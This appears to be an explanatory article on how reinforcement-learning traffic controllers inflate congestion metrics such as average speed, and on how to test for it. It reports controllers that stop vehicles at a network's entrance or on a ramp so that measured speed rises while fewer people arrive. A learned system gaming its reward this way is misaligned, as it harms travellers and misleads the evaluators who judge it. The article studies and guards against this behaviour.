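# How learned controllers manipulate traffic congestion metrics, and how to test for it

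## Traffic networks, congestion metrics and learned controllers

Since the second half of the 2010s, researchers have trained computer programs to relieve road congestion, either by driving a small share of the vehicles in ordinary traffic or by switching the traffic lights. These programs, called learned controllers, acquire their behaviour by trial and error in a simulator. Their designers judge them by a metric, such as the average speed on the road, the number of vehicles that leave it per hour, or the average delay. A learned controller can improve the metric while people's journeys get worse. How this happens depends largely on how jams form and on what the simulator does with a car when there is no room for it on the road.

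### How jams form, and what a few vehicles can do about them

A traffic jam can form without an accident or an obstacle. Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 human drivers on a single-lane circular track of 230 metres, with no merges or traffic lights. Waves of braking travelled backwards around the track and brought some of the cars to a complete stop, as Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) recount in *Flow*. When cars follow one another closely, a driver who slows a little makes the next driver slow a little more, until somebody stops. Cars move forward through the resulting stop-and-go wave while the wave moves back up the road, typically at about 15 km/h, according to Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*.

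When a driver merges from an on-ramp into a tightly packed lane, the car behind is the first to brake hard, and the cars behind it bunch up.

A loss of lanes does more lasting damage. Every road has a capacity, the largest flow it can carry, and up to that limit vehicles leave as fast as they arrive. Once a jam forms where the road narrows, the flow out of it falls below what the road carried just before, a capacity drop that Treiber and colleagues put at around 20% in typical cases. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, reproduced the drop in a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes become two and then one. They tested inflows between 400 and 3,500 vehicles per hour, running each inflow 20 times. No jam formed below 2,300 vehicles per hour, but above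 2,500 one formed almost every time, and the outflow of human-driven traffic then fell to about 1,550. The jam did not dissolve until the inflow had stayed low for a long while.

Automated vehicles (AVs) can counteract both effects even when they are few, because on a road where nobody can overtake, an AV sets the pace for everyone behind it. If one vehicle in ten is an AV, each AV leads nine human drivers on average. Near a merge, AVs can help by making room for joining vehicles. *Autonomous vehicles for social good* (Vinitsky, 2019) describes trained AVs that accelerate as they approach a ramp, opening gaps between vehicles so that those behind a joining car can brake gently. *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the AV instead slows smoothly before the ramp to let a vehicle in, which makes its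 followers slow smoothly too.

Where lanes disappear, the AV acts as a moving traffic light. It waits at the entrance to the bottleneck with its queue behind it, keeping the inflow below the level at which capacity drops. In the Bay Bridge model, this raised the flow through the bottleneck by 20% when 5% of vehicles were AVs and by 33% when 40% were. Those figures assume no lane changes. When lane changes were allowed, the gain at low shares of AVs shrank sharply, because other vehicles quickly moved into an AV's lane whenever it set off, and the AV could no longer restrict the inflow.

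A good controller often holds vehicles back, which makes a bad one hard to recognise. A queue outside the bottleneck is worth having if it lets more vehicles per hour through; otherwise it delays vehicles for no benefit. Someone who looks only at the free-flowing road beyond the queue may see much the same thing in both cases.

### How a controller learns

In reinforcement learning, a program improves through repeated attempts at a task that returns a score. At each time step it receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses an action, and gets back a number (the reward). The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network with adjustable weights. One simulation run of fixed length is an episode. Training searches for the weights that make the total reward over an episode as large as possible on average:

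$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, and $T$ for the length of the episode. Many implementations also count later rewards slightly less.

In the merge experiments of Cui and colleagues, for example, the state holds five numbers for each AV: its speed, the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and the gaps to both. The action is an acceleration for each AV. The program gets no rules about ramps or right of way beyond the safety limits the simulator enforces.

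The usual training algorithm in this work is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO repeatedly runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. To limit each adjustment, it compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once that ratio passes a limit, commonly 0.8 on one side and 1.2 on the other, further change in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. Without such a limit, a single update can ruin a working policy. The Bay Bridge study instead used TD3, which learns from a stored buffer of past experience.

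Both procedures distinguish good runs from bad ones only by the reward, without reference to traffic as people experience it. If stopping a car produces a larger total reward than letting it merge, training makes stopping more likely, whether or not anybody wanted that. The reward explains this behavior, and calling it "cheating" adds nothing to the explanation.

### The simulated road and its drivers

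Most of the experiments run in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle individually. Flow, which Wu and colleagues developed at the University of California, Berkeley, connects SUMO to libraries of learning algorithms. At each step, Flow passes the policy's accelerations to SUMO, advances the simulation by a fraction of a second, reads the new positions and speeds, computes the reward, and returns the results to the algorithm. A researcher sets up an experiment by choosing a road layout, a mix of vehicles, what the AVs can sense, a starting arrangement, and a set of metrics.

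Flow computes the reward from those metrics. For a circular track, Wu and colleagues rewarded the average speed of all vehicles and penalised acceleration. Kheterpal, Parvate and colleagues, in a paper also titled *Flow*, list other ready-made rewards, including reaching a target speed and minimising total delay. This is convenient, but it means controllers tend to be trained on whatever is easy to compute in the simulator.

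The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) of Treiber and colleagues represents human drivers with an equation that gives a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which that gap is shrinking.

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

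The first part of the bracket represents the driver's tendency to speed up, which weakens as the speed nears the desired speed $v_0$. The last term represents the tendency to brake, which grows as the actual gap shrinks below the desired gap $s^*$. Wu and colleagues give typical values: a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap $T$ of one second, a standing distance $s_0$ of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration $a$ of 1 m/s², a comfortable deceleration $b$ of 1.5 m/s², and an exponent $\delta$ of 4. With these values, a driver in steady traffic at 10 m/s keeps a gap of about 12 metres. Flow adds a little random noise to the acceleration. Evenly spaced IDM traffic is unstable over a wide range of densities and develops stop-and-go waves, so researchers accept it as a stand-in for real traffic.

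It is a stand-in with limits that matter here. The equation contains no impatience. An IDM driver stuck behind a stationary AV simply waits, for the whole episode if need be, and a controller that blocks a road in simulation meets none of the resistance that it would meet outside. (The Bay Bridge study used a different driver model, SUMO's default, which has the same limitation.)

### Open and closed networks

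Average speed is a fairly trustworthy metric on a circular track, which is a closed network with a fixed set of vehicles. Because the cars and the track stay the same, a higher average speed means that more cars pass each point per hour. Kheterpal and colleagues trained one AV among 41 simulated human drivers on a two-lane ring, and it learned to swerve from lane to lane so that no other vehicle could pass. The manoeuvre looks alarming, though police cars do something similar to slow traffic ahead of an accident. The average speed of all vehicles rose from 2.83 to 3.11 m/s, and this average included every car because none could leave the ring or be kept from entering it.

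In an open network, where vehicles enter and leave, several quantities that are equal in smooth traffic can differ in congestion. Demand is the number of vehicles scheduled to enter per hour. Inflow is the number that actually enter, and outflow is the number that leave. Throughput is the rate at which vehicles pass through the network or a point in it; measured at the exits, it equals outflow. In the small merge network that Cui and colleagues studied, demand was 2,000 vehicles per hour on a 700-metre main road and 200 on the ramp. When traffic backs up to the entrance, SUMO has no room for the next vehicle and keeps it outside, so inflow falls below demand. An AV can cause this by slowing down just after it enters.

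The test problems that shaped this field mix the two kinds of network. *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) built them on Flow so that research groups could compare results. It has four scenarios, with eleven variants in total: a figure-of-eight track that crosses itself, an on-ramp merge, a grid of traffic lights, and the Bay Bridge bottleneck. A poster by Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues lists the scores for PPO and three other algorithms beside those of a human baseline, in which a model of human driving controls every vehicle in the same traffic.

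| Scenario | Metric | Human baseline | PPO | Best of the four algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight, 1 AV and 13 human drivers | Average speed (m/s) | 4.2 | no score | 8.2 |
| Merge, 10% AVs | Average speed (m/s) | 7.4 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Grid of 3 × 3 intersections | Average delay (s), lower is better | 280 | 296 | 270 |
| Bottleneck, 10% AVs, no lane changes | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | 1,023 | 1,167 | 1,360 |

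The 2018 results are uneven. PPO did worse than the baseline on the grid, and its gain at the bottleneck was small compared with the spread between runs, about ±260 vehicles per hour. Average speed roughly doubled at the merge, apparently the strongest result. But the merge is an open network, so average speed alone is not enough to tell whether the AVs smoothed the traffic or reduced the number of vehicles in the network.

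### Metric, reward and true objective

The designers' true objective is something like short travel times for everyone who wants to travel. Nobody can measure this completely, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, as the metric. The reward is the number that training maximises, and it may differ from the metric because a sensible metric can make a poor training signal. For example, when an AV decides to enter a bottleneck, the effect on outflow appears only many time steps later, and by then it is unclear whose decision helped. The reward in the 2018 merge problem therefore favours speeds close to a target and penalises short gaps, while the published score is average speed.

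Terminology varies between papers. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the terms "proxy reward" and "true reward". Its true reward for traffic is itself computed from commute time and acceleration, so it is better to think of it as a closer proxy than as the true objective.

Manipulation is behaviour that improves the metric while making the true objective worse. For example, an AV merging from a ramp onto a busy highway slows the highway traffic a little, so the traffic moves faster if the AV stops on the ramp instead. Because the cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, the average speed of all vehicles rises, but the people in the AV and in the cars behind it never arrive. Pan and colleagues trained controllers that behaved this way.

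The definition excludes controllers that simply perform badly. If a controller lowers the average speed and also lengthens journeys, the metric correctly reflects its poor performance. The definition also doesn't require intent, so applying it doesn't depend on knowing what happens inside the controller's neural network. It takes only two measurements, one of the metric and one of something closer to the true objective, provided that the second covers the people whom the first may have missed.

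That suggests that anyone choosing a metric or judging a claimed improvement should first define the metric exactly, including which vehicles and which stretch of road it counts. The next step is to train a controller with that metric as its reward, because a flaw that never shows up in ordinary driving may appear only when a controller is rewarded for exploiting it. The trained controller should then be compared with the human baseline on other measures, such as inflow, outflow and the travel time of every scheduled vehicle. If the metric improves while those get worse, the remedy is to change what the metric counts or constrain what the controller may do. Either change can open a new way to score well, so the controller should then be retrained from scratch with the change in place.

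## Working out what average speed leaves uncounted

An evaluator can find many of a metric's weak points in its formula before anyone trains a controller. This involves writing out the formula, noting which vehicles and moments it covers, and looking for changes that would raise the result without getting anyone to their destination sooner. Average speed is a good metric to start with because it showed the most impressive-looking gain in the 2018 benchmarks of Vinitsky and colleagues, and Vinitsky presented a high benchmark score as an improvement in real-world congestion metrics, including average speed.

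### The formula

Cui and colleagues call the benchmark metric by its full name, time-average sample-average speed, and define it as

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} v_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps in the episode. Their merge experiments used 2,000 half-second steps, or about 17 minutes. The number of vehicles in the network at step $t$ is $n_t$, and $v_{i,t}$ is the speed of vehicle $i$ at that step. The part in brackets is the average speed of the vehicles present at step $t$ (the sample average), and the outer sum averages those values over all steps.

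If vehicles enter at a constant rate whatever the controller does, this metric ranks controllers in the same order as outflow or average delay would, according to Cui and colleagues. The trouble starts when the controller can change $n_t$. Dividing by $n_t$ means that the score at each step depends on how fast the vehicles are going and not at all on how many there are. A single car at the speed limit scores as high as any traffic can. (With no cars at all the formula would divide by zero, and the average-speed function in Flow returns zero in that case.)

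### Vehicles outside the network

Suppose that $n$ vehicles are on the road with an average speed of $\bar v_t$, and that one of them, travelling at speed $v_j$, had never got in. If the others drive exactly as before, the average changes by

$$\frac{\bar v_t - v_j}{n-1}$$

Keeping out a vehicle that is slower than average raises the average speed, even if no other vehicle goes faster. Usually the others do speed up because they have more room, which raises the average further.

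Whether the road is doing its job better is a separate matter, and it depends on the flow. Flow equals density (vehicles per unit of road) times speed. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains why: during a short time $\Delta t$, the vehicles that pass a fixed point are those that were within a distance $u\,\Delta t$ upstream of it, where $u$ is their speed. For a stretch of length $L$ at one instant, *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) writes the flow as the sum of the speeds divided by the length, which comes to

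$$q = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = \frac{n\,\bar v_t}{L}$$

As an illustration, take a single-lane road of 700 metres, the length of the main road in the merge network. The numbers are invented.

| | Crowded road | Nearly empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the road | 20 | 5 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 7 | 25 |
| Road length per vehicle (m) | 35 | 140 |
| Flow (vehicles per hour) | 720 | about 643 |

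Average speed more than triples while the flow falls by about 11%. The textbook's reasoning gives the same result. On the crowded road, the vehicles within 70 metres upstream of a given point pass it in ten seconds. With one vehicle every 35 metres, that is two vehicles. On the nearly empty road, the vehicles within 250 metres pass the point in the same time, but with one every 140 metres, that is fewer than two on average.

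If 720 vehicles an hour keep arriving at the entrance of the nearly empty road, about 77 an hour cannot get in. After 1,000 seconds, the length of an episode, about 21 are waiting outside, roughly as many as were on the crowded road at first. $n_t$ excludes them, so their wait does not affect the score. On a real highway, they would be standing on the stretch before this one and slowing it down. *Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and proposes a speed metric that includes the wait.

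The same arithmetic gives a quick check on a claimed improvement. Flow stays constant only if speed rises by the same factor as the number of vehicles falls, so five vehicles would need to travel at 28 m/s to match the crowded road's flow. If the speed limit is 30 m/s, an average of fewer than about 4.7 vehicles cannot match that flow at any legal speed. Reports of average speed should therefore include the average number of vehicles on the road. When Cui and colleagues trained a controller on average speed, for example, speed rose while inflow and outflow both fell below the human baseline.

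### Crowded moments and empty ones

Dividing by $T$ causes a different problem, because every time step then counts equally, however few vehicles are present.

In another invented example, one vehicle travels at 30 m/s in the first of two steps, and 29 vehicles travel at 2 m/s in the second. The metric averages 30 and 2 to get 16 m/s, although 29 of the 30 recorded speeds were 2 m/s. Real traffic cannot change that much from one step to the next, but the arithmetic is the same if each step stands for half an episode.

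Dividing the total distance by the total time avoids this. The vehicles cover 30 metres plus 29 times 2 metres, or 88 metres in total, in 30 vehicle-seconds. That gives an average of about 2.9 m/s.

This second average comes from a set of definitions that Edie proposed in 1963, according to *Modified generalized definitions for the traffic flow*. TU Delft's *Microscopic and macroscopic traffic flow variables*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives them from a diagram with time on one axis and position along the road on the other, where each vehicle traces a line. Draw a rectangle that covers a stretch of length $L$ and a period of duration $D$. Within it, vehicle $i$ covers a distance $d_i$ and spends a time $r_i$. Edie's flow, density and speed are then

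$$q = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{L D}, \qquad k = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{L D}, \qquad u = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

With these definitions, flow equals density times speed exactly, even in uneven traffic, where measurements made in other ways may not satisfy this equation. The three quantities are also easy to compute. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) notes that the sums can be built up one vehicle path at a time, and a simulator already records the paths.

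In a simulation with equal time steps, Edie's speed weights each step by the number of vehicles present. Its relation to the benchmark metric follows from a little algebra:

$$u = \bar v + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_t, \bar v_t)}{\bar n}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of vehicles over the episode. The covariance is negative when the crowded steps are also the slow ones, which is normal in congestion, so the benchmark metric is normally too high. In the two-step illustration, the covariance is −196 and $\bar n$ is 15, so the correction lowers the average speed from 16 m/s to 2.9 m/s.

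When traffic flows freely, the difference can be negligible. In a worked example from TU Delft, vehicles recorded for three minutes along 1,200 metres of one direction of a two-lane road covered 70.6 kilometres in 0.888 vehicle-hours, an average of 79.5 km/h. When the period is split in two, the average is 75.4 km/h for the first part and 82.2 km/h for the second. The plain average of those two speeds is 78.8 km/h, less than 1% below the overall figure. The choice of average matters mostly when jams form and dissolve within an episode, which is the situation these controllers are trained for.

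A controller could exploit the equal weighting of time steps by holding vehicles at the entrance for most of the episode and then letting them in as one slow bunch. The long, nearly empty period would score well, and the bunch would lower the speed only in the few steps when it was on the road. Edie's speed weights each step by the number of vehicles on the road, so those few steps would count for more.

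Edie's speed still leaves out vehicles that never enter the road. In the 700-metre illustration, it is also 7 m/s on the crowded road and 25 m/s on the nearly empty one, because a car waiting outside adds neither distance nor time to the rectangle. Edie's flow for the same rectangle, however, falls from 720 to 643. Someone who switches to his definitions should therefore report flow as well as speed.

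### A few stopped vehicles among many fast ones

A vehicle inside the network can be counted at every step and still have little influence on the average. Suppose 48 vehicles are on a highway and two are waiting on a ramp. If the two merge, all 50 travel at 23.5 m/s. If they never leave the ramp, the other 48 travel at 25 m/s and the average over all 50 is 24 m/s, which is higher even though two vehicles never arrive.

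In general, stopping $k$ of $n$ vehicles lowers the average speed by a share of $k/n$. Stopping them still raises the average overall if letting them go would slow the traffic by a larger share, which here means more than 4%. The AV that Pan and colleagues found waiting on the ramp benefits from the same trade-off. Edie's speed does not help, since it also comes to 24 m/s in this example. It includes all 50 vehicles, but the gains of the other 48 outweigh the losses of the two that are stopped.

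A different weighting can reverse the result. The speed part of the reward in the 2018 merge problem compares every vehicle's speed with a target speed $v^*$, and Flow computes it as

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - v^*)^2}}{v^*\sqrt{n}}$$

with a floor at zero. Because the shortfalls are squared, one large shortfall costs more than many small ones that add up to the same total. With a target of 25 m/s, leaving the two vehicles on the ramp scores 0.80 and letting them merge scores 0.94, so merging now wins. The sum still runs only over vehicles in the network, so this reward does not charge for keeping others out.

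Flow's developers had evidently seen this kind of behaviour. The library includes a penalty for nearly stationary vehicles, which its documentation describes as a way to discourage controllers from "gamifying a network". By default, the penalty applies below 0.3 m/s. A car moving at 0.31 m/s avoids it, though it would take about 38 minutes to cover 700 metres, more than twice the length of an episode in the merge experiments.

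### What changes on a closed ring

On a ring, no vehicle can be left waiting outside, so $n_t$ is constant. The covariance between vehicle numbers and speed is therefore zero, and the benchmark metric equals Edie's speed. A researcher who applies the same formula to a merge can no longer rely on it, because $n_t$ varies there.

Only the problem of the few stopped vehicles remains, and whether it arises depends on the road. On a single-lane ring, a stopped car soon holds up everyone behind it, and the average speed drops sharply. On a two-lane ring with 42 vehicles, like the one in Kheterpal and colleagues' experiment, a parked car that the others can pass lowers the average by about 2.4%. If parking it made the others more than about 2.4% faster, the average would rise.

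### Four questions for any metric

The name of a metric is a poor guide to what it measures. Flow offers a reward for minimising total delay, which sounds like an alternative to average speed. For each vehicle present, the function takes the difference between $v_{\text{top}}$, the highest speed limit in the network, and the vehicle's speed, as a fraction of $v_{\text{top}}$. It then adds up these fractions and rescales the sum by the number of vehicles. Leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the result is

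$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{v_{\text{top}} - v_i}{v_{\text{top}}} = \frac{\bar v_t}{v_{\text{top}}}$$

This is average speed divided by a constant, so a controller trained to minimise this kind of delay is trained on average speed, with all the weaknesses above. It is safer to ignore the metric's name and use its formula or code to answer four questions.

- Which vehicles does it count? They might be all those scheduled to enter, those that did enter, those on the road at the moment, or those that finished their trip. An average over finished trips leaves out everyone still stuck when the episode ends, who are likely to have had the worst journeys.

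- Which stretch of road does it cover? Flow's target-speed reward accepts a list of road segments and ignores the rest. In the merge network, a researcher who listed only the 100 metres after the merge would leave out the ramp and the 600 metres of highway before it, where the queue forms.

- Which period does it cover, and is that period the same for every vehicle? In one design that Cui and colleagues tried, each AV collected a reward only while it was in the network, in proportion to the average speed of all vehicles. If everyone travels at speed $v$, an AV collects at a rate proportional to $v$ for a time of $L/v$, and the total is the same at any speed. Driving faster gains it nothing, and an AV that stops while others keep moving goes on collecting. With this reward and no bonus for leaving, the researchers saw an AV stop and let the merging vehicles go by at full speed. Average speed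 over the whole network fell to 1.54 m/s, against 7.27 for the human baseline. That was a training failure and not manipulation, but the formula explains it.

- What weight does each vehicle or moment get? The benchmark metric gives equal weight to each time step, and Edie's speed gives equal weight to each second that a vehicle spends on the road. A detector in the road surface gives equal weight to each vehicle that passes, and fast vehicles pass more often. TU Delft shows that the plain average of detector speeds is too high by $\sigma^2/u$, where $u$ is the true average speed on the road and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the speeds there. In free-flowing traffic at 110 km/h with a standard deviation of 15, the detector average is 112. In congestion at 10 km/h with a standard deviation of 12, it is 24, more than double the true figure. In steady traffic the harmonic mean (the number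 of vehicles divided by the sum of $1/v_i$) corrects the error, but a car that never reaches the detector is missing from both averages.

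## Training a controller on the metric and checking other measures

A metric's formula shows which shortcuts it leaves open, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a learned controller uses one and how much that harms traffic. Cui and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and General Motors, ran such an experiment on the merge problem from the 2018 benchmarks. They trained a controller with average speed as the reward, then compared it with human traffic on inflow and outflow, which were not used in training. They repeated this with two other rewards. The procedure works for any metric that a simulator can compute.

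### The merge and the three rewards

The road is the same 700-metre merge as before, with a 200-metre ramp. Demand is 2,000 vehicles per hour on the main road and 200 on the ramp, which is more than the merge can carry when humans drive. One in ten vehicles on the main road is an AV, at even intervals. The ramp has only simulated human drivers.

A single neural network controls up to five AVs at once, taking them in the order they enter. It chooses an acceleration for each AV every half-second. The AVs can accelerate at up to 2.6 m/s² and brake at up to 4.5 m/s². Training with PPO took 500 rounds of 20 episodes, each 1,000 seconds long, or about 116 days of simulated traffic.

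The first reward is the average speed of the vehicles on the road at that step, as a fraction of the maximum speed. The second is the number of vehicles that leave the road during the step. The third, which Cui and colleagues call the original Flow reward, came with the 2018 benchmark.

The first two rewards, summed over an episode, are constant multiples of the average-speed metric and the outflow, respectively. With these PPO settings, training maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward counts 1% less for every step it lies in the future. A reward 50 seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, so training favours quick gains over slow ones.

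For each reward, the researchers trained three controllers from scratch and kept the one with the highest total reward. They ran it in 100 simulations with a fixed set of random seeds, which vary when vehicles arrive.

### The fastest road and the fewest arrivals

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Outflow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 7.27 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
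| Trained on average speed | 19.34 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| Trained on the original Flow reward | 18.95 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Trained on outflow | 16.21 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

All three controllers more than doubled the average speed. The one trained on average speed had the highest, as expected, but it also had the lowest inflow and outflow. Compared with the baseline of jammed human traffic, 18% fewer vehicles entered and 11% fewer left.

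The ranking of the four therefore depends on the metric. The controller trained on average speed ranks first by average speed, and human traffic ranks last. The controller trained on outflow ranks first by outflow, and the one trained on average speed ranks last, behind human traffic. Choosing the controller trained on average speed over the one trained on the original Flow reward because it is faster would gain 2% in speed and lose 20% in outflow.

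Vinitsky and colleagues scored the merge by average speed alone, and even with 33% AVs their best score was 17.3 m/s. On nearly the same road, a controller with lower throughput than ordinary drivers would have ranked first by average speed.

The other two rewards also serve as experimental controls. With the same road, number of AVs and algorithm, the controller trained on outflow raised outflow by 16% and inflow by 8%, and more than doubled the speed. So the reward explains why fewer vehicles got through, rather than the presence of AVs or a weakness of PPO.

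We can also use the rates to estimate roughly where the vehicles were when an episode ended. Demand is about 611 vehicles in 1,000 seconds. If the road starts empty and the published rates are averages over the whole episode, those vehicles are divided as follows.

| Controller | Left the road | Still on the road | Never got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 433 | 46 | 132 |
| Trained on average speed | 383 | 8 | 220 |
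| Trained on the original Flow reward | 479 | 12 | 120 |
| Trained on outflow | 501 | 17 | 93 |

In human traffic, 46 vehicles are still on the road, most of them presumably in the jam, where they lower the average speed. With the controller trained on average speed, only 8 are on the road, while 220 wait outside, where the metric does not count them. The controller therefore leaves 228 vehicles that have not finished their journey, 50 more than in human traffic.

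Low inflow alone would be weak evidence of harm. In another of Cui and colleagues' experiments, each AV drove itself using only the speeds and gaps of the nearest vehicles. Inflow was 1,658 vehicles per hour, lower than in human traffic, but outflow was higher, at 1,611. In human traffic, more vehicles entered the road but then stood in congestion. At a given demand, the number of people who have not yet arrived depends only on how many have left the road, so the evidence against the controller trained on average speed is the fall in outflow. The fall in inflow helps to explain why outflow fell.

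### Blocking the entrance

Cui and colleagues' explanation is that a controller can hold up incoming vehicles until those already on the road have enough space to reach full speed. An AV only needs to slow down just after it enters, and SUMO then keeps the vehicles behind it from entering. The AV counts as a slow vehicle for a while, but then it has an empty road ahead.

The published numbers are consistent with this account, though they do not include the paths of individual vehicles. Inflow was 317 vehicles per hour lower than with human traffic. The ramp's total demand is only 200 vehicles per hour, so shutting off the ramp cannot explain the whole drop. At least 117 vehicles per hour of the reduction must have come from the main road, where the AVs are.

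Carvalho observed the behaviour directly in *Using autonomous vehicles to improve traffic conditions*, a master's thesis at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. She built almost the same merge in Flow and SUMO, with 700 metres of single-lane main road, a demand of 2,000 vehicles per hour on the main road and 100 on the ramp, and 10% AVs. She began with a reward based on the speed of the traffic. The AVs learned to stop at the beginning of the main road, which blocked the inflow, wait until the road ahead was clear, and then speed through. Average speed was high, but outflow fell.

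Carvalho gives no figures for this controller, so her account supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the loss was. As a workaround, she added an outflow term to the reward, with nine times the weight of the speed term. The retrained controller reached 14.25 m/s, compared with 7.08 m/s for human traffic, and an outflow of 1,560 vehicles per hour, compared with 1,440. In the simulation replays, the AVs near the entrance still slowed down, but they now did so when a wave formed at the merge. This made the vehicles behind them slow early, and the wave died out. Because both controllers held vehicles back near the entrance, the outflow figures were needed to distinguish them.

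### Manipulation and failed training

A controller that has learned badly can also let few vehicles through, so it helps to check first whether the controller beat the human baseline on its own reward. The controller trained on average speed beat it by a factor of 2.7, so its training had worked and the fault was in what the reward measured. Two other results from Cui and colleagues look similar but have a different cause.

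The first comes from a much longer road, modelled on Interstate 696 in Michigan and simplified to a single lane with one merge. The main road runs 3.1 kilometres before the merge and 5.1 after it, with the same demand as before. The researchers trained one controller to drive up to 30 AVs along the whole road. They also tried controlling only the AVs in a window around the merge, about the size of the small road network, while the AVs elsewhere drove like humans. The last row of the table shows the controller trained on the small merge, used in that window without further training.

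| Controller on I-696 | Average speed (m/s) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Outflow (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 16.27 | 2,185 | 937 |
| Whole road, trained on outflow | 19.57 | 562 | 367 |
| Whole road, trained on the original Flow reward | 14.95 | 1,165 | 638 |
| Window around the merge, trained on outflow | 17.05 | 2,171 | 1,017 |

(Outflow is low in every row partly because a vehicle at 16 m/s needs more than eight minutes to reach the end, about half the episode.)

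The controller trained on outflow over the whole road let out 61% fewer vehicles than human traffic did, so the outflow metric correctly showed that it had failed at what it was rewarded for. Yet it had the highest average speed of any controller on this road, 20% above the baseline. An evaluator who looked only at speed would have preferred it to the window controller, which increased outflow by 9% and speed by 5% while letting in almost as many vehicles as human traffic did.

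Judged by average speed, this controller meets the definition of manipulation, because the metric improved while the traffic got worse, even though nothing in the training favoured speed. Judged by outflow, it is just a bad controller. Average speed can therefore mislead an evaluator even about a controller that was never trained on it, if the controller accidentally blocks the entrance.

In the human baseline on this road, nearly all the arriving vehicles get onto the road, because the merge is so far from the entrance that the jam rarely reaches the entrance within an episode. By the same calculation as before, only about 4 vehicles are waiting outside at the end, compared with about 455 under the failed controller. The average speed therefore includes almost all the delayed vehicles in the human baseline but leaves out most of them under the failed controller.

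Cui and colleagues give three reasons why training on the whole road went wrong. First, the number of possible situations and actions grows exponentially with the number of AVs. Second, the reward covers hundreds of vehicles, most of which the controller barely affects, so the effect of its own choices is hard to pick out. Third, the reward comes late. Under the training settings, a vehicle that passes the merge at 20 m/s needs about 254 seconds, or 508 steps, to reach the end of the road. Rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so when an AV makes room for that vehicle, the vehicle's later exit counts for about 0.6% of its full reward, which leaves almost no training signal for good behaviour at the merge.

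With the original Flow reward, speed, inflow and outflow over the whole road were also all below the baseline, so the problem would have been visible in any of these metrics. Even in the window around the merge, outflow was never higher than with human traffic, although it had been 11% higher on the small merge. A reward that passes the test on one road can fail on another, so it needs to be tested again on each new road.

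In the second result, mentioned earlier, each AV drove itself and collected the shared speed reward only while it was on the road. Average speed fell to 1.54 m/s, outflow was 271 vehicles per hour (about 17% of the baseline), and inflow was 567 vehicles per hour. This would not have looked like a success under any version of the average-speed metric.

The reward at each step was the same as in the first experiment, but in the first experiment it added up over the whole episode, so an AV could not collect it for longer by staying. Cui and colleagues report that in this experiment, an AV could get more reward early in training by staying longer, and that training could then get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve even though a very different policy would score better.

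A rough calculation supports them. Training in this experiment maximised a discounted total, in which a reward counted 0.2% less for each step it lay in the future. An AV that crosses the 700 metres at 16 m/s takes about 88 steps and collects the average speed at each step, for a discounted total of about 1,290. An AV that stays for the whole episode, with traffic averaging 1.54 m/s, gets about 760. Staying scores higher only without the discount, at about 3,080 against 1,400. The AVs would therefore have done better to drive on, so they stayed because training had got stuck, not because they had found a clever way to score well.

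The remedy left the metric alone and changed the reward. With a bonus of 20 for each AV that leaves the road, outflow rose to 1,745 vehicles per hour, 12% above human traffic, and average speed to 13.1 m/s. The speed reward cannot exceed 1 per step, so the bonus is worth at least 20 steps of traffic at maximum speed. Several other combinations also worked:

| Penalty per step on the road | Weight of shared speed | Bonus for leaving | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
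|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 1,745 | 13.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1,750 | 16.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,622 | 13.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,791 | 15.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 20 | 1,797 | 16.03 |

A penalty for each step on the road, without the bonus or the shared speed reward, did about as well as the bonus. The best results came from combining the penalty and the bonus with a small share of the speed reward. Average speed can therefore be part of the reward even on an open network, as long as another term rewards vehicles for getting through and someone checks the outcome with another measure.

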